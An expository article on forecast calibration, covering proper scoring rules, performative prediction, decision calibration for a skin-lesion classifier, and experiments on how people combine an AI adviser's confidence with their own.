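# When calibrated confidence is the wrong target: forecasts and advice that change what people do

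## What calibration promises, and how a forecast can change its own outcome

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Weather services, hospital risk calculators and AI systems that advise people on serious choices all give probabilities, and calibration justifies taking these probabilities at face value.

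For an adviser, though, calibration can be the wrong goal. A perfectly calibrated forecast can leave a person no closer to a decision. If the forecast does change what the person does, it may also change the probability of the outcome. For example, a patient who learns that they have a high risk of heart attack starts taking a pill, which lowers the risk.

### Ten sore throats

Suppose ten patients come to a clinic with sore throats. The doctor takes a swab from each, and in two days the laboratory will report which infections are bacterial. Five will turn out to be. Meanwhile a computer model gives five of the patients an 80% chance of a bacterial infection and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the 80% patients prove to have one, and one of the 20% patients. The model is calibrated. (Ten cases could never settle the matter for a real forecaster, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

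*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines calibration formally. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v it uses, the average of y among the cases with forecast v equals v. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor can meet this definition by giving every case the overall average. In the clinic, where five of the ten patients have a bacterial infection, that predictor would give all ten a 50% chance. The forecast is calibrated, but the doctor can't use it to tell the patients apart, so she must treat all of them or none.

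Two calibrated forecasters can therefore give the same patient different probabilities, such as 80% and 50%, because each number describes the average of a different group. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for a small group of patients with a particular medical history. Calibration checked only over all cases together, without regard to other information, is called *marginal* calibration, and it does not rule out such errors.

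The flat 50% forecast lacks *discrimination*, the ability to rank cases that will have the event above cases that will not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly picked case with the event has a higher forecast than a randomly picked case without it, with ties counting half. The 80/20 forecast has an AUC of 0.8, and the flat forecast has 0.5, no better than chance. Discrimination depends only on the order of the forecasts. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a predictor that gives 60% where the true frequency is 80%, and 40% where it is 20%. On the ten patients, this predictor would still have an AUC of 0.8, but it would not be calibrated.

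### Scoring rules and the assumption beneath them

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) is the source of the *Brier score*. In its usual form for a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Averaged over the ten patients, the 80/20 forecast scores 0.16, the 60/40 forecast 0.20 and the flat 50% forecast 0.25. A miscalibrated forecaster can therefore score better than a calibrated one if the miscalibrated forecaster has some information about who is ill.

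The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that happens scores minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers use the negative of this score as the loss when training large language models.

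Both are *proper scoring rules*. In the standard definition, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score this takes two lines. Let q be the true probability and p the report:

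expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report p does not appear in the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p = q, so a forecaster does best by reporting their actual belief, q. The same is true of the logarithmic score. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and the slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q.

The algebra holds q fixed while p varies. The computer scientist John McCarthy made that assumption explicit in a 1956 paper on the value of information: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The principal is whoever pays for the forecast. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik recalling the paper, McCarthy (1981) described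 a customer who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The payment has to motivate him to state his actual beliefs. The customer then chooses an action, and her payoff depends on both the action and the weather. Her action may well depend on the forecast, but it does not affect the weather.

### When to act on a number

Suppose an antibiotic has a cost C of 3 units for anyone who takes it, counting money and side effects, and a benefit B of 10 units for a patient whose infection is bacterial and none for anyone else. If p is the probability that the infection is bacterial, the expected gain from treating is pB − C, which is positive when p > C/B. So the rule is to treat if the probability exceeds 30%.

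Forecasters know this as the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. A typical user must decide whether to pay for protection against ice on the road. The probability at which protection becomes worthwhile depends on the user. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone with a heavier umbrella could be right to leave it at home given the same forecast.

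With the 30% threshold, the three forecasts for the ten patients lead to these results:

| Forecast | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score | Patients treated | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.16 | 5 | 25 |
| 60% or 40% | No | 0.8 | 0.20 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% for everyone | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 20 |

The 60/40 forecast ranks the patients as well as the 80/20 forecast does, but it leads the doctor to treat five patients at "40%" whose real chance is 20%. If the antibiotic cost 5 instead, the threshold would be 50%, she would treat only the five patients with the higher probability under either forecast, and the miscalibration would do no harm. Hu and Wu's example shows that stated numbers can be off by 20 percentage points on average without harming a person whose threshold is one half. A wrong number does harm when somebody's threshold lies between the number and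 the truth. A forecaster with many users can't know all their thresholds, which is a good reason to want calibration at every value.

Hu and Wu, citing earlier work by Foster and Vohra, state the resulting guarantee for users who trust the forecasts and pick the action that looks best by them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no such user, whatever her payoffs, would have gained from a blanket change of policy, such as leaving untreated everyone she had treated. When forecasts are calibrated, the event happens at rate v among cases with forecast v, so the payoff she calculates for each action is the average payoff she will get, and the action that looks best is the best on average.

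This strong promise makes calibrated forecasts safe to act on in a static world. But it applies only to people who have no information besides the forecast, and it assumes that their actions don't affect the event.

### A diagnosis, a prognosis and a rain dance

The sore throats are a problem of diagnosis: the forecast changes what the doctor does but not what is already on the swab. In such a problem, a calibrated forecast can fail only by being a poor guide to the choice, as the flat 50% was. This can also happen when the doctor knows more than the model. Suppose that the one bacterial case among the five 20% patients is also the only one with a fever, and that the model had no access to temperatures. A doctor who has noticed that fever pattern gains 7 by treating that patient against the forecast. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't apply to a doctor who has information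 the model lacks.

Full calibration is harder to achieve when there are many possible diagnoses instead of two, so a forecaster may aim for something narrower. *Decision calibration* requires only that people acting on the forecasts can estimate the loss from each action correctly on average, for a stated class of loss functions and decision rules.

With a prognosis the event itself can move. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, draw the line with two policymakers. One sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Both would like to know about rain, but the umbrella needs a prediction and the rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If π is the payoff, X the action and Y the outcome, the value of doing a little more of X is

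dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the action's value at a given outcome, and calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The product is the action's value through its effect on Y, and calculating that requires causal knowledge. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so ∂Y/∂X is zero and a forecast is enough.

Real decisions are not already sorted this way. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to predict which patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, since these patients go through the pain of surgery for little benefit. They left out deaths in the first month (1.4% of patients, against 4.2% in the rest of the year) because the operation itself might have caused them. Leaving out those deaths makes this an umbrella problem, provided that surgery has no effect on later deaths.

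In much of medicine no such cut is possible, because the treatment exists to change the outcome the model predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) mentions cholesterol-lowering drugs, which doctors give to people with a high predicted risk of heart attack. If the drugs work, fewer of those people have heart attacks than the model predicted. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes the general problem, in which a forecast correctly identifies people at high risk, somebody helps them, and the forecast then looks wrong.

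A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that estimates survival for patients who might go on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose estimated chance of survival is below 10%, those patients lose a treatment that might have saved them. Their survival may get worse, and improvements in the machine would go unnoticed because these patients never receive it.

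### When the forecast moves the event

A forecast is *performative* if publishing or using it changes the probability of the event it forecasts. The *response function* f gives the true probability f(p) of the event once the forecaster has reported p. A *fixed point* is a report p for which f(p) = p, so it is accurate after it has had its effect.

Take a patient whose risk of a heart attack is 40% without treatment and 15% with it, and suppose, artificially, that the chance of the doctor treating equals whatever risk the forecaster states. Then

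f(p) = 0.40(1 − p) + 0.15p = 0.40 − 0.25p

A forecaster who reports 40%, the risk for an untreated patient, lowers the actual risk to 30%. Over many such patients, a calibration check would show that the forecasts were ten points too high. Reporting 32%, the fixed point, would result in a risk of 32%.

Some response functions have no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above 50% then leads to no outbreak, and any forecast at or below 50% leads to one, so no forecast is correct. The sudden jump at 50% causes the problem, since a continuous response function always has at least one fixed point.

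Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways a forecast can be the best available. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no alternative would score better on the data that the forecast itself brought about. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would score better when each is scored on the data it would itself bring about. They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the resulting data give no reason to doubt the forecast even though a better one may exist.

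For the heart patient, the stable report is the fixed point, 32%. The optimal report under the Brier score is 35%, although the true risk is then only about 31%. Once q becomes f(p), the forecaster can influence the term q(1 − q) in the algebra above. A slight overstatement prompts more treatment, which makes the outcome a little easier to predict. The optimal report also depends on the score used. Kim and Perdomo point out that a loss can reward accuracy, or it can leave out the forecast and reward only good outcomes. If it counts only heart attacks, the optimal report is 100%.

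Three objectives could therefore replace calibration when a forecast changes its own outcome. Proper scoring rules reward the accuracy of each report. Decision calibration lets people rely on the calculations they make with a forecast before they choose. Performative stability requires that a forecast still fit the data it has helped to create. A forecast of 100% would keep the heart patient safest, but it fails to meet any of these objectives.

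## A skin-lesion classifier: fitting forecasts to the decisions they feed

When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a forecast can pass the usual calibration check and still lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that turns a photograph of a skin lesion into probabilities for three conditions. A hundred patients get the same forecast:

| | Benign | Melanoma | Other |
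|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Actual frequency | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The usual check covers only the condition with the highest probability. The classifier gives "benign" 60% for each of 100 lesions, and 60 of them are benign, so it passes. Now suppose that a missed melanoma costs 10 units and that treatment costs 2, whatever the lesion turns out to be. The classifier gives melanoma 30%, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, and the doctor treats. But only ten of the patients have melanoma, so waiting would have cost an average of 1 unit per patient. The hospital spends 200 units treating the whole group, when waiting would have cost 100.

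In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) looked at the problem from the seller's side. A company sells one skin classifier to many healthcare providers, who have different treatments available and different costs. It can't train the model for each provider's costs, which may also change when a new treatment arrives. Zhao and colleagues wanted one guarantee that the company could give all of them.

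### What the seller can promise

Let p be the forecast for a patient, which is now a list of probabilities, one for each condition. Let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of taking action a when the condition is y. A decision rule δ turns each forecast into an action. Let Y be the patient's real condition, and let Ŷ be an imaginary condition drawn at random with the probabilities in p. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for a class of cost functions if

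E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p))]

for every cost function ℓ in the class and every rule δ that is optimal, going by the forecasts, for some cost function in the class. E stands for the average over all patients. The hospital can work out the left-hand side from the forecasts before it treats anybody. The right-hand side is what it will really pay.

The hundred patients show why the definition has to include rules the hospital isn't using. If the hospital treats them all, it expects to pay 2 per patient and does pay 2, so it has no reason to suspect the forecast from its costs. But the forecast puts the cost of waiting at 3, when the real cost is 1. If the class also includes a hospital whose treatment costs 4, that hospital's optimal rule is to wait, and the forecasts fail the test.

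Decision calibration brings two guarantees. Zhao and colleagues call one of them *accurate loss estimation*: a hospital that follows the forecasts knows its average cost in advance. This is useful because the hospital may never learn what many of its patients really had. The other is *no regret*, which means that the hospital could not have lowered its average cost by switching to a rule that suits some other costs in the class. The proof takes one line. Let δ* be the rule that is cheapest according to the forecasts and δ′ any rival in the class:

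real cost of δ* = predicted cost of δ* ≤ predicted cost of δ′ = real cost of δ′

Both equalities follow from decision calibration, and the inequality holds because δ* is the rule with the lowest expected loss under the forecasts. For the hundred patients, the equality on the right fails.

### Which costs the familiar checks cover

Zhao and colleagues proved that the older kinds of calibration are each decision calibration for a particular class of loss functions. The check on the most likely condition, called *confidence calibration*, covers a person who must either name the condition or say "I don't know". Their loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for abstaining. Under these losses, mistaking a melanoma for a mole is no worse than the reverse, which is true at few hospitals.

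*Classwise calibration* checks each condition separately, so that among all patients with a 30% forecast for melanoma, 30% have melanoma. It would have caught the error in the opening example. It covers separate penalties for false alarms and misses on one condition at a time, but it can fail when a decision depends on several conditions together. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum point out in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) that a classifier can be calibrated for "cat" and for "dog" but far from calibrated for "cat or dog".

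The same thing can happen with two skin cancers and two harmless conditions. Take three groups of patients, all the same size:

| Group | | Melanoma | Carcinoma | Mole | Keratosis | Either cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forecast | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| | Actual | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| B | Forecast | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| | Actual | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
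| C | Forecast | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| | Actual | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Each of the four conditions passes. For melanoma, for instance, groups A and B both have a 20% forecast, and their actual frequencies of 10% and 30% average 20%. But a hospital that biopsies whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 30% will biopsy everyone in group A, whose real chance is 20%.

*Distribution calibration* rules this out. It requires that, among patients who get the same full list of probabilities, the actual frequency of each condition matches its listed probability. It is equivalent to decision calibration for every possible cost function, so it is the ideal promise for a seller to make. But checking it takes a lot of data. Even if a classifier rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists for seven conditions, and checking each one requires enough patients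 who received it.

No test can get round this, as Gopalan and colleagues proved. Suppose every list is right in one world, while in another all patients with the same list have the same condition, picked once at random using the probabilities in that list. The forecasts in the second world are badly wrong, since every list should have given one condition 100%. Yet the data from the two worlds look alike until two patients have the same list. The number of patients this takes grows with the square root of the number of lists, and the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

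### Why a short list of actions helps

Hospitals choose among only a few actions, such as treating, waiting or perhaps doing a biopsy. Zhao and colleagues therefore aimed for decision calibration for all cost functions with at most K actions.

Any such cost function divides the possible forecasts into K regions, according to which action is cheapest. The boundaries between regions are straight, because an expected cost is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Everyone in a region gets the same action, so overestimates and underestimates within the region cancel out in the average cost. Only the average error in each region matters. Write Y and Ŷ as lists with a 1 for the patient's condition and 0 for the others. The forecasts are decision-calibrated to within ε if, for every division into K regions with straight boundaries,

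Σₐ ‖E[(Ŷ − Y) · 1(δ(p) = a)]‖ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the actions. The indicator 1(δ(p) = a) is 1 for patients who get action a and 0 for the rest, and the double bars denote the length of the error vector. If the hundred patients were the whole population, their average error would be (0, 0.2, −0.2), with a length of about 0.28.

With N patients and C conditions, the error in estimating this sum is of order K^1.5 × C/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. So the number of patients needed grows as a power of the number of conditions instead of exponentially. Zhao and colleagues also show that little is lost by this, because once a hospital has fixed its costs, it can replace each forecast with the average forecast in its region. This leaves at most K different forecasts (two for a hospital that only treats or waits), which recommend the same actions as before and are fully distribution-calibrated.

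The recalibration algorithm works on a finished classifier:

1. Take its forecasts for a set of patients whose diagnoses are known and who were not in the training data.
2. Search for the division into K regions that has the largest total error.
3. In each region, subtract the average forecast from the actual frequencies.
4. Add this difference to every forecast in the region, and adjust the result if it is no longer a valid set of probabilities.
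5. Repeat until no division has a total error above ε.

If a region contained only the hundred patients, step 4 would move 20 percentage points from melanoma to "other". The forecast would become 60%, 10% and 30%, and the doctor would wait. Usually a region contains patients with many different forecasts. Step 4 shifts all of those forecasts by the same amount, and later rounds may separate the patients.

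Every round lowers the squared error of the forecasts. Since that error can't fall below zero, the process stops after on the order of K/ε² rounds. Because the error has to fall, the algorithm also can't reach its goal by throwing the classifier's information away. Otherwise it could give everybody the overall frequencies, which would be decision-calibrated, just as the flat 50% forecast for sore throats was calibrated.

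Step 2 is difficult in practice because sharp boundaries leave no slope for a computer to follow in its search. Zhao and colleagues made the boundaries gradual, so that a patient near a boundary counts partly towards each neighbouring region, and then searched with gradient methods.

### The 2021 experiments

They tested the method on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories. Their classifier, an image network from 2017 called DenseNet-121, was right about 90% of the time. They used roughly 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for the final test. Before recalibrating, they applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw scores by a single constant and then turns them into probabilities.

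One experiment used a loss function based on medical knowledge, with a high loss for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss for treating a harmless one. Before recalibration, the actual loss was generally much higher than the hospital would have predicted from the forecasts, but afterwards the two almost matched.

For a broader test, Zhao and colleagues generated 500 random cost functions with three actions, drawing the cost of each action for each condition from a normal distribution. They measured the gap between predicted and real cost, relative to the size of the costs. Both the average gap and the largest of the 500 shrank more than with Dirichlet calibration, a method that fits a flexible correction to the whole list of probabilities. About five rounds were enough. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, and the real cost of the decisions fell slightly.

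They then used pretrained networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, with between 10 and 1,000 classes. They recalibrated on 40,000 images and tested on 10,000. The gap shrank here too, though by less with 1,000 classes, where the algorithm needed more rounds and was more likely to overfit. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average. Dirichlet calibration did much worse as the number of classes grew.

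The results show a large improvement in the hospital's estimates of its own losses, but only a small improvement in its decisions. The 500 loss functions were also chosen at random, without regard to medicine, so one may well assign a high loss to treating melanoma and a low loss to ignoring it. Testing on them shows that the method works for many kinds of losses, but not how much patients would benefit.

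### The search turns out to be hard

Zhao and colleagues described decision calibration as efficient to check and achieve. Gopalan and colleagues noticed that the proof covered only the number of patients needed, not the computing time, and that the gradient search was a heuristic not guaranteed to find the worst division. They then proved that, even with two actions, the task is as hard as finding the straight boundary that best separates two kinds of points when many of the labels are wrong. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do that in time polynomial in the number of conditions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, still speak of polynomial-time verification, but given this proof, that can only be true of the amount of data needed.

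The proof concerns what happens as the number of conditions grows, so a hospital whose classifier covers only seven needn't worry about it. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, it means that a seller who searches for a bad division without finding one can't be sure that none exists.

Because the sharp boundaries cause the difficulty, Gopalan and colleagues propose giving them up. Their *projected smooth calibration* checks the forecasts using only weights that change gradually with the probabilities. It guarantees that for any set of conditions, such as "either cancer", the stated probability is close to that of some perfectly calibrated forecast. For a fixed tolerance, the computing time is polynomial in the number of conditions, but it rises steeply as the tolerance tightens.

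A nearly calibrated forecast can be of little use, though, to somebody who acts only when the forecast crosses a threshold. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and 49.99% on the other half. It rains on all of the 49.99% days and none of the 50.01% days. The forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated forecast, which would be 50% every day. But a person who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% will be wrong every day.

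### Measuring the harm to decisions

Hu and Wu, whose 60/40 forecaster appeared in the sore-throat example, proposed a measure that detects this failure. Their *Calibration Decision Loss* is the most that anyone facing a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if each forecast were replaced by the actual frequency behind it. The 60/40 forecasts harmed a doctor with a 30% threshold but not one with a 50% threshold, and the measure uses the loss of whichever doctor loses most. For the rain forecaster it is 1, the highest possible value, because replacing the forecasts takes the umbrella carrier from always wrong to always right.

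A more common measure is the expected calibration error, the average distance between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Hu and Wu proved that Calibration Decision Loss is at least the square of this error and at most twice it. An average error of 10 percentage points could therefore mean a loss from 0.01 to 0.2. They also gave an algorithm for a forecaster who makes one prediction a day and can assume nothing about the future. After T days, the algorithm's Calibration Decision Loss is of order 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can reduce the expected calibration error that fast.

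Hartline and colleagues found that adding random noise can repair forecasts that are close to calibrated but not exactly so. If the rain forecaster randomly shifts each number up or down by a few points, a published 51% will come about equally often from rainy days and dry ones, so it will rain on about half of the 51% days. For forecasts at a distance ε from calibration, the right amount of noise reduces the Calibration Decision Loss to order √ε, and they proved that no method of adjusting the forecasts can do better in general. For the rain forecaster, ε is 0.0001, so the loss falls from 1 to order 0.01. The forecasts no longer mislead the umbrella carrier, though she is still wrong about half the time.

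Calibration Decision Loss can't be estimated for an existing classifier from any finite number of cases. If the classifier gives every patient a slightly different probability, there is only one outcome to check each probability against, so a "correction" that changes each forecast to match its outcome, 0 or 1, will always look perfect. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by limiting which corrections count. The loss can be estimated efficiently if a correction may not reverse the order of the forecasts, or may reverse it only a limited number of times. Requiring only that the corrected forecast change gradually with the original is not enough.

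This is a reasonable limit for most purposes, since a doctor rarely has grounds to treat patients at 40% and leave those at 60% untreated. It also helps justify isotonic regression, which practitioners have used for decades. The method sorts cases by forecast and, wherever the actual frequency falls as the forecast rises, merges the neighbouring cases and gives them all their average frequency. It would merge the rain forecaster's two kinds of days and forecast 50% for all of them. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues proved that this single correction does nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for every proper scoring rule, and so for every decision problem. Their results cover only yes-or-no events.

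### Checking only the costs that matter

When there are many conditions, another option is to stop trying to satisfy every possible buyer. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) has the user state a utility, meaning a payoff for each combination of forecast and outcome. The method compares the payoff she expects with the payoff she gets, among all cases where her expected payoff falls in a given interval, and reports the worst interval. The number of cases needed for this comparison doesn't depend on the number of conditions.

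They tried it on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. For a list of standard utilities, the worst error was 0.124 before any correction and 0.045 after temperature scaling. Their own correction, which repeatedly finds the worst interval and adjusts the forecasts there, reduced it to 0.022. They also drew 1,500 utilities at random from each of two broader families. Of the corrections, vector scaling did best when the payoff depended on how highly the classifier had ranked the right answer, and worst when it depended only on what the right answer was. A seller therefore needs some idea of what buyers will do with the forecasts to choose a recalibration method well.

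Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that they put reliable estimates of utility ahead of optimal decisions. The hundred patients from the opening example show how this can leave a bad decision in place. A hospital that checks only its own policy of treating them expects a loss of 2 and incurs a loss of 2. The forecast therefore passes with no error, and the hospital keeps losing twice as much as it would by waiting. To detect this, it would also have to check the forecast's estimate of the loss from waiting.

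Errors can also cancel within a single utility. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, study diagnoses that form a tree, such as benign or malignant, then the type of cancer. Suppose an untreated melanoma does 10 units of harm and an untreated carcinoma does 5. A classifier gives a 40% chance of cancer, split evenly between the two, so the predicted harm of waiting is 0.4 × 7.5 = 3. In reality, 30% of the patients have cancer and all of it is melanoma, so the actual harm is also 0.3 × 10 = 3. The classifier overestimates cancer and underestimates melanoma, but the two errors cancel in the total. A doctor who only wants to know whether a lesion is malignant would still be misled.

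Futami and colleagues measure the error at each branch before adding the errors up, and correct the branches one at a time. In a simulation with eight outcomes, correcting only the total left errors at the branches, while their method removed more of them as the data grew. Their method also reduced branch errors on records of seriously ill hospital patients. Like Hegazy and colleagues, they caution that correctly predicting average utility doesn't make the decision optimal.

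### Whose average, and whose choices

All these guarantees hold only on average. Zhao and colleagues warn that the seller's guarantee is to the hospital, which can't extend it to each patient. Decision calibration considers only decision rules that depend on the forecast alone, so it can miss errors within subgroups, just as marginal calibration can. Zhao and colleagues suggest requiring calibration within subgroups too, but expect this to be much harder when the input is an image. The averages are also taken over a particular population, so recalibrating at one hospital won't protect a second hospital where melanoma is more common among patients with the same forecasts.

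The definition also assumes that the hospital's action doesn't affect Y, which is true of a diagnosis like this one but often not of a prognosis.

Both guarantees hold for a hospital that always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss. Tang and colleagues relax this by modelling people who choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss), so actions with lower predicted losses are more likely but not certain. With β = 1, a doctor who sees predicted losses of 2 for treating and 3 for waiting treats 73% of the time. Because a small change in the forecast now makes only a small change in behaviour, the amount of data needed for decision calibration depends on the number of actions and the tolerance, not on how complicated the losses are. The computing time is polynomial only if another method can find the worst errors. The doctor in this model still goes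 by the predicted losses alone, whereas a real doctor also has her own opinion of the lesion.

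## Two experiments on how people use an adviser's stated confidence

A doctor who examines a patient before seeing the AI's forecast has two probabilities to work with, the AI's and her own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that if she treats patients more readily when either probability is higher, which seems sensible, she may be unable to make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated AI. They later ran an experiment to see how much this matters in practice. An older experiment had found that people did better when the AI overstated its confidence.

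### How two good opinions can conflict

Imagine six equally large groups of patients with sore throats. The AI gives each patient a 40%, 50% or 80% chance of a bacterial infection, and the doctor has low, medium or high confidence of her own that the infection is bacterial. This table gives the share of each group that really has one:

| Doctor's own confidence | AI: 40% | AI: 50% | AI: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
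| Low | 20% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no patients |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated, since each column averages to the number at its head. The doctor is also a good judge, because bacterial infections become more common as her confidence rises, from 20% to 50% to 60%.

Now suppose that the antibiotic costs 5 units and is worth 10 to a patient with a bacterial infection, so the doctor should treat whenever the chance exceeds 50%. Treating a patient from an 80% group gains 3 units on average, and treating one from a 20% group loses 3. With one patient from each group, the doctor could gain 9 units by treating the three from the 80% groups. To do that, though, she would have to treat the patient she has medium confidence about at "50%" and not the patient she has high confidence about at the same "50%". A doctor who puts more trust in higher confidence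 won't do this. The most she can gain is 6, by treating all four of these patients. (Going by the AI alone or by her own opinion alone, she would gain 3.)

The problem is that the AI is calibrated over all patients together but not among those the doctor feels sure about. Among those patients, the actual probability is 80% when the AI's stated probability is 40%, and 20% when it is 50%. A better AI wouldn't necessarily help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that the same problem can occur even when the AI gives the exact probability given everything in its data, because the doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the data.

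What the AI lacks here is *human alignment*, which requires that the event is never less likely when both the AI's confidence and the person's own confidence are higher. (One of them may also stay the same.) The *maximum alignment error* is the size of the worst violation. If a is the AI's confidence and h the person's, it is

MAE = max [P(event | a, h) − P(event | a′, h′)], over all a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

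In the table, moving from medium to high confidence at "50%" lowers the chance of infection from 80% to 20%, so the error is 0.6. The *expected alignment error* is the average violation over all pairs of groups that can be compared this way. Pairs in the right order count as zero, so it is usually much smaller.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also proved that the loss can be kept small when the alignment error is small. In the antibiotic example, a doctor who trusts higher confidence more can keep the loss per patient to at most 12.5 units times the maximum alignment error. This limit is loose, since it allows a loss of 7.5 units per patient when the actual loss is 0.5.

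Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which means calibrating the AI separately within several groups of cases, defined here by the doctor's own level of confidence. She would state her confidence first. For a patient she felt sure about, the AI would then give 80% instead of 40%, and 20% instead of 50%. The new numbers are still calibrated, and she can safely treat whenever the AI's number is above 50%.

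Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in existing data on real decisions. The data covered 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm and guessing whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Advice improved people's answers on all four tasks, but people with advice beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was best. Because the tasks differ in many other ways, the researchers called for an experiment that would vary alignment within a single task.

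### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025) reports an experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident they were that the picked card was red, and guessed its colour. Then they saw the AI's confidence and could change their minds. A correct final guess won a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

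The AI was calibrated by construction. Each of its confidence values went with two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than it implied and one with fewer by the same amount. For example, if the two piles had 20 and 30 red cards, the AI would give 38% for both, which is the correct average.

To vary the alignment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez kept the AI the same and changed which cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample of the pile. Another saw a sample that exaggerated how far the pile differed from the AI's number. If the pile had more red cards than the AI implied, the computer favoured red cards by four to one, and if it had fewer, it favoured black ones. A third group saw misleading samples, in which the computer favoured the opposite colour. A participant in this group would typically see about 12 red cards from the pile with 20, but only about 4 from the pile with 30. Given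 the same number from the AI, people would be more confident of red when red was less likely.

A fourth group also saw misleading samples, but with a realigned AI. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez realigned the AI using data from 302 of the participants. They grouped those participants' rounds into four levels by the person's confidence, then split each level into five ranges by the AI's confidence. The realigned AI gave the average share of red cards in the matching range.

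Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured these errors in the four groups:

| Cards shown | AI | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Original | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated | Original | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Misleading | Original | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
| Misleading | Realigned | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

A developer who checked only calibration would have missed the problem, because calibration error was lowest in the two groups with misleading cards. Realignment cut the expected alignment error to about a third of its original value, but the maximum error stayed above half of its original value.

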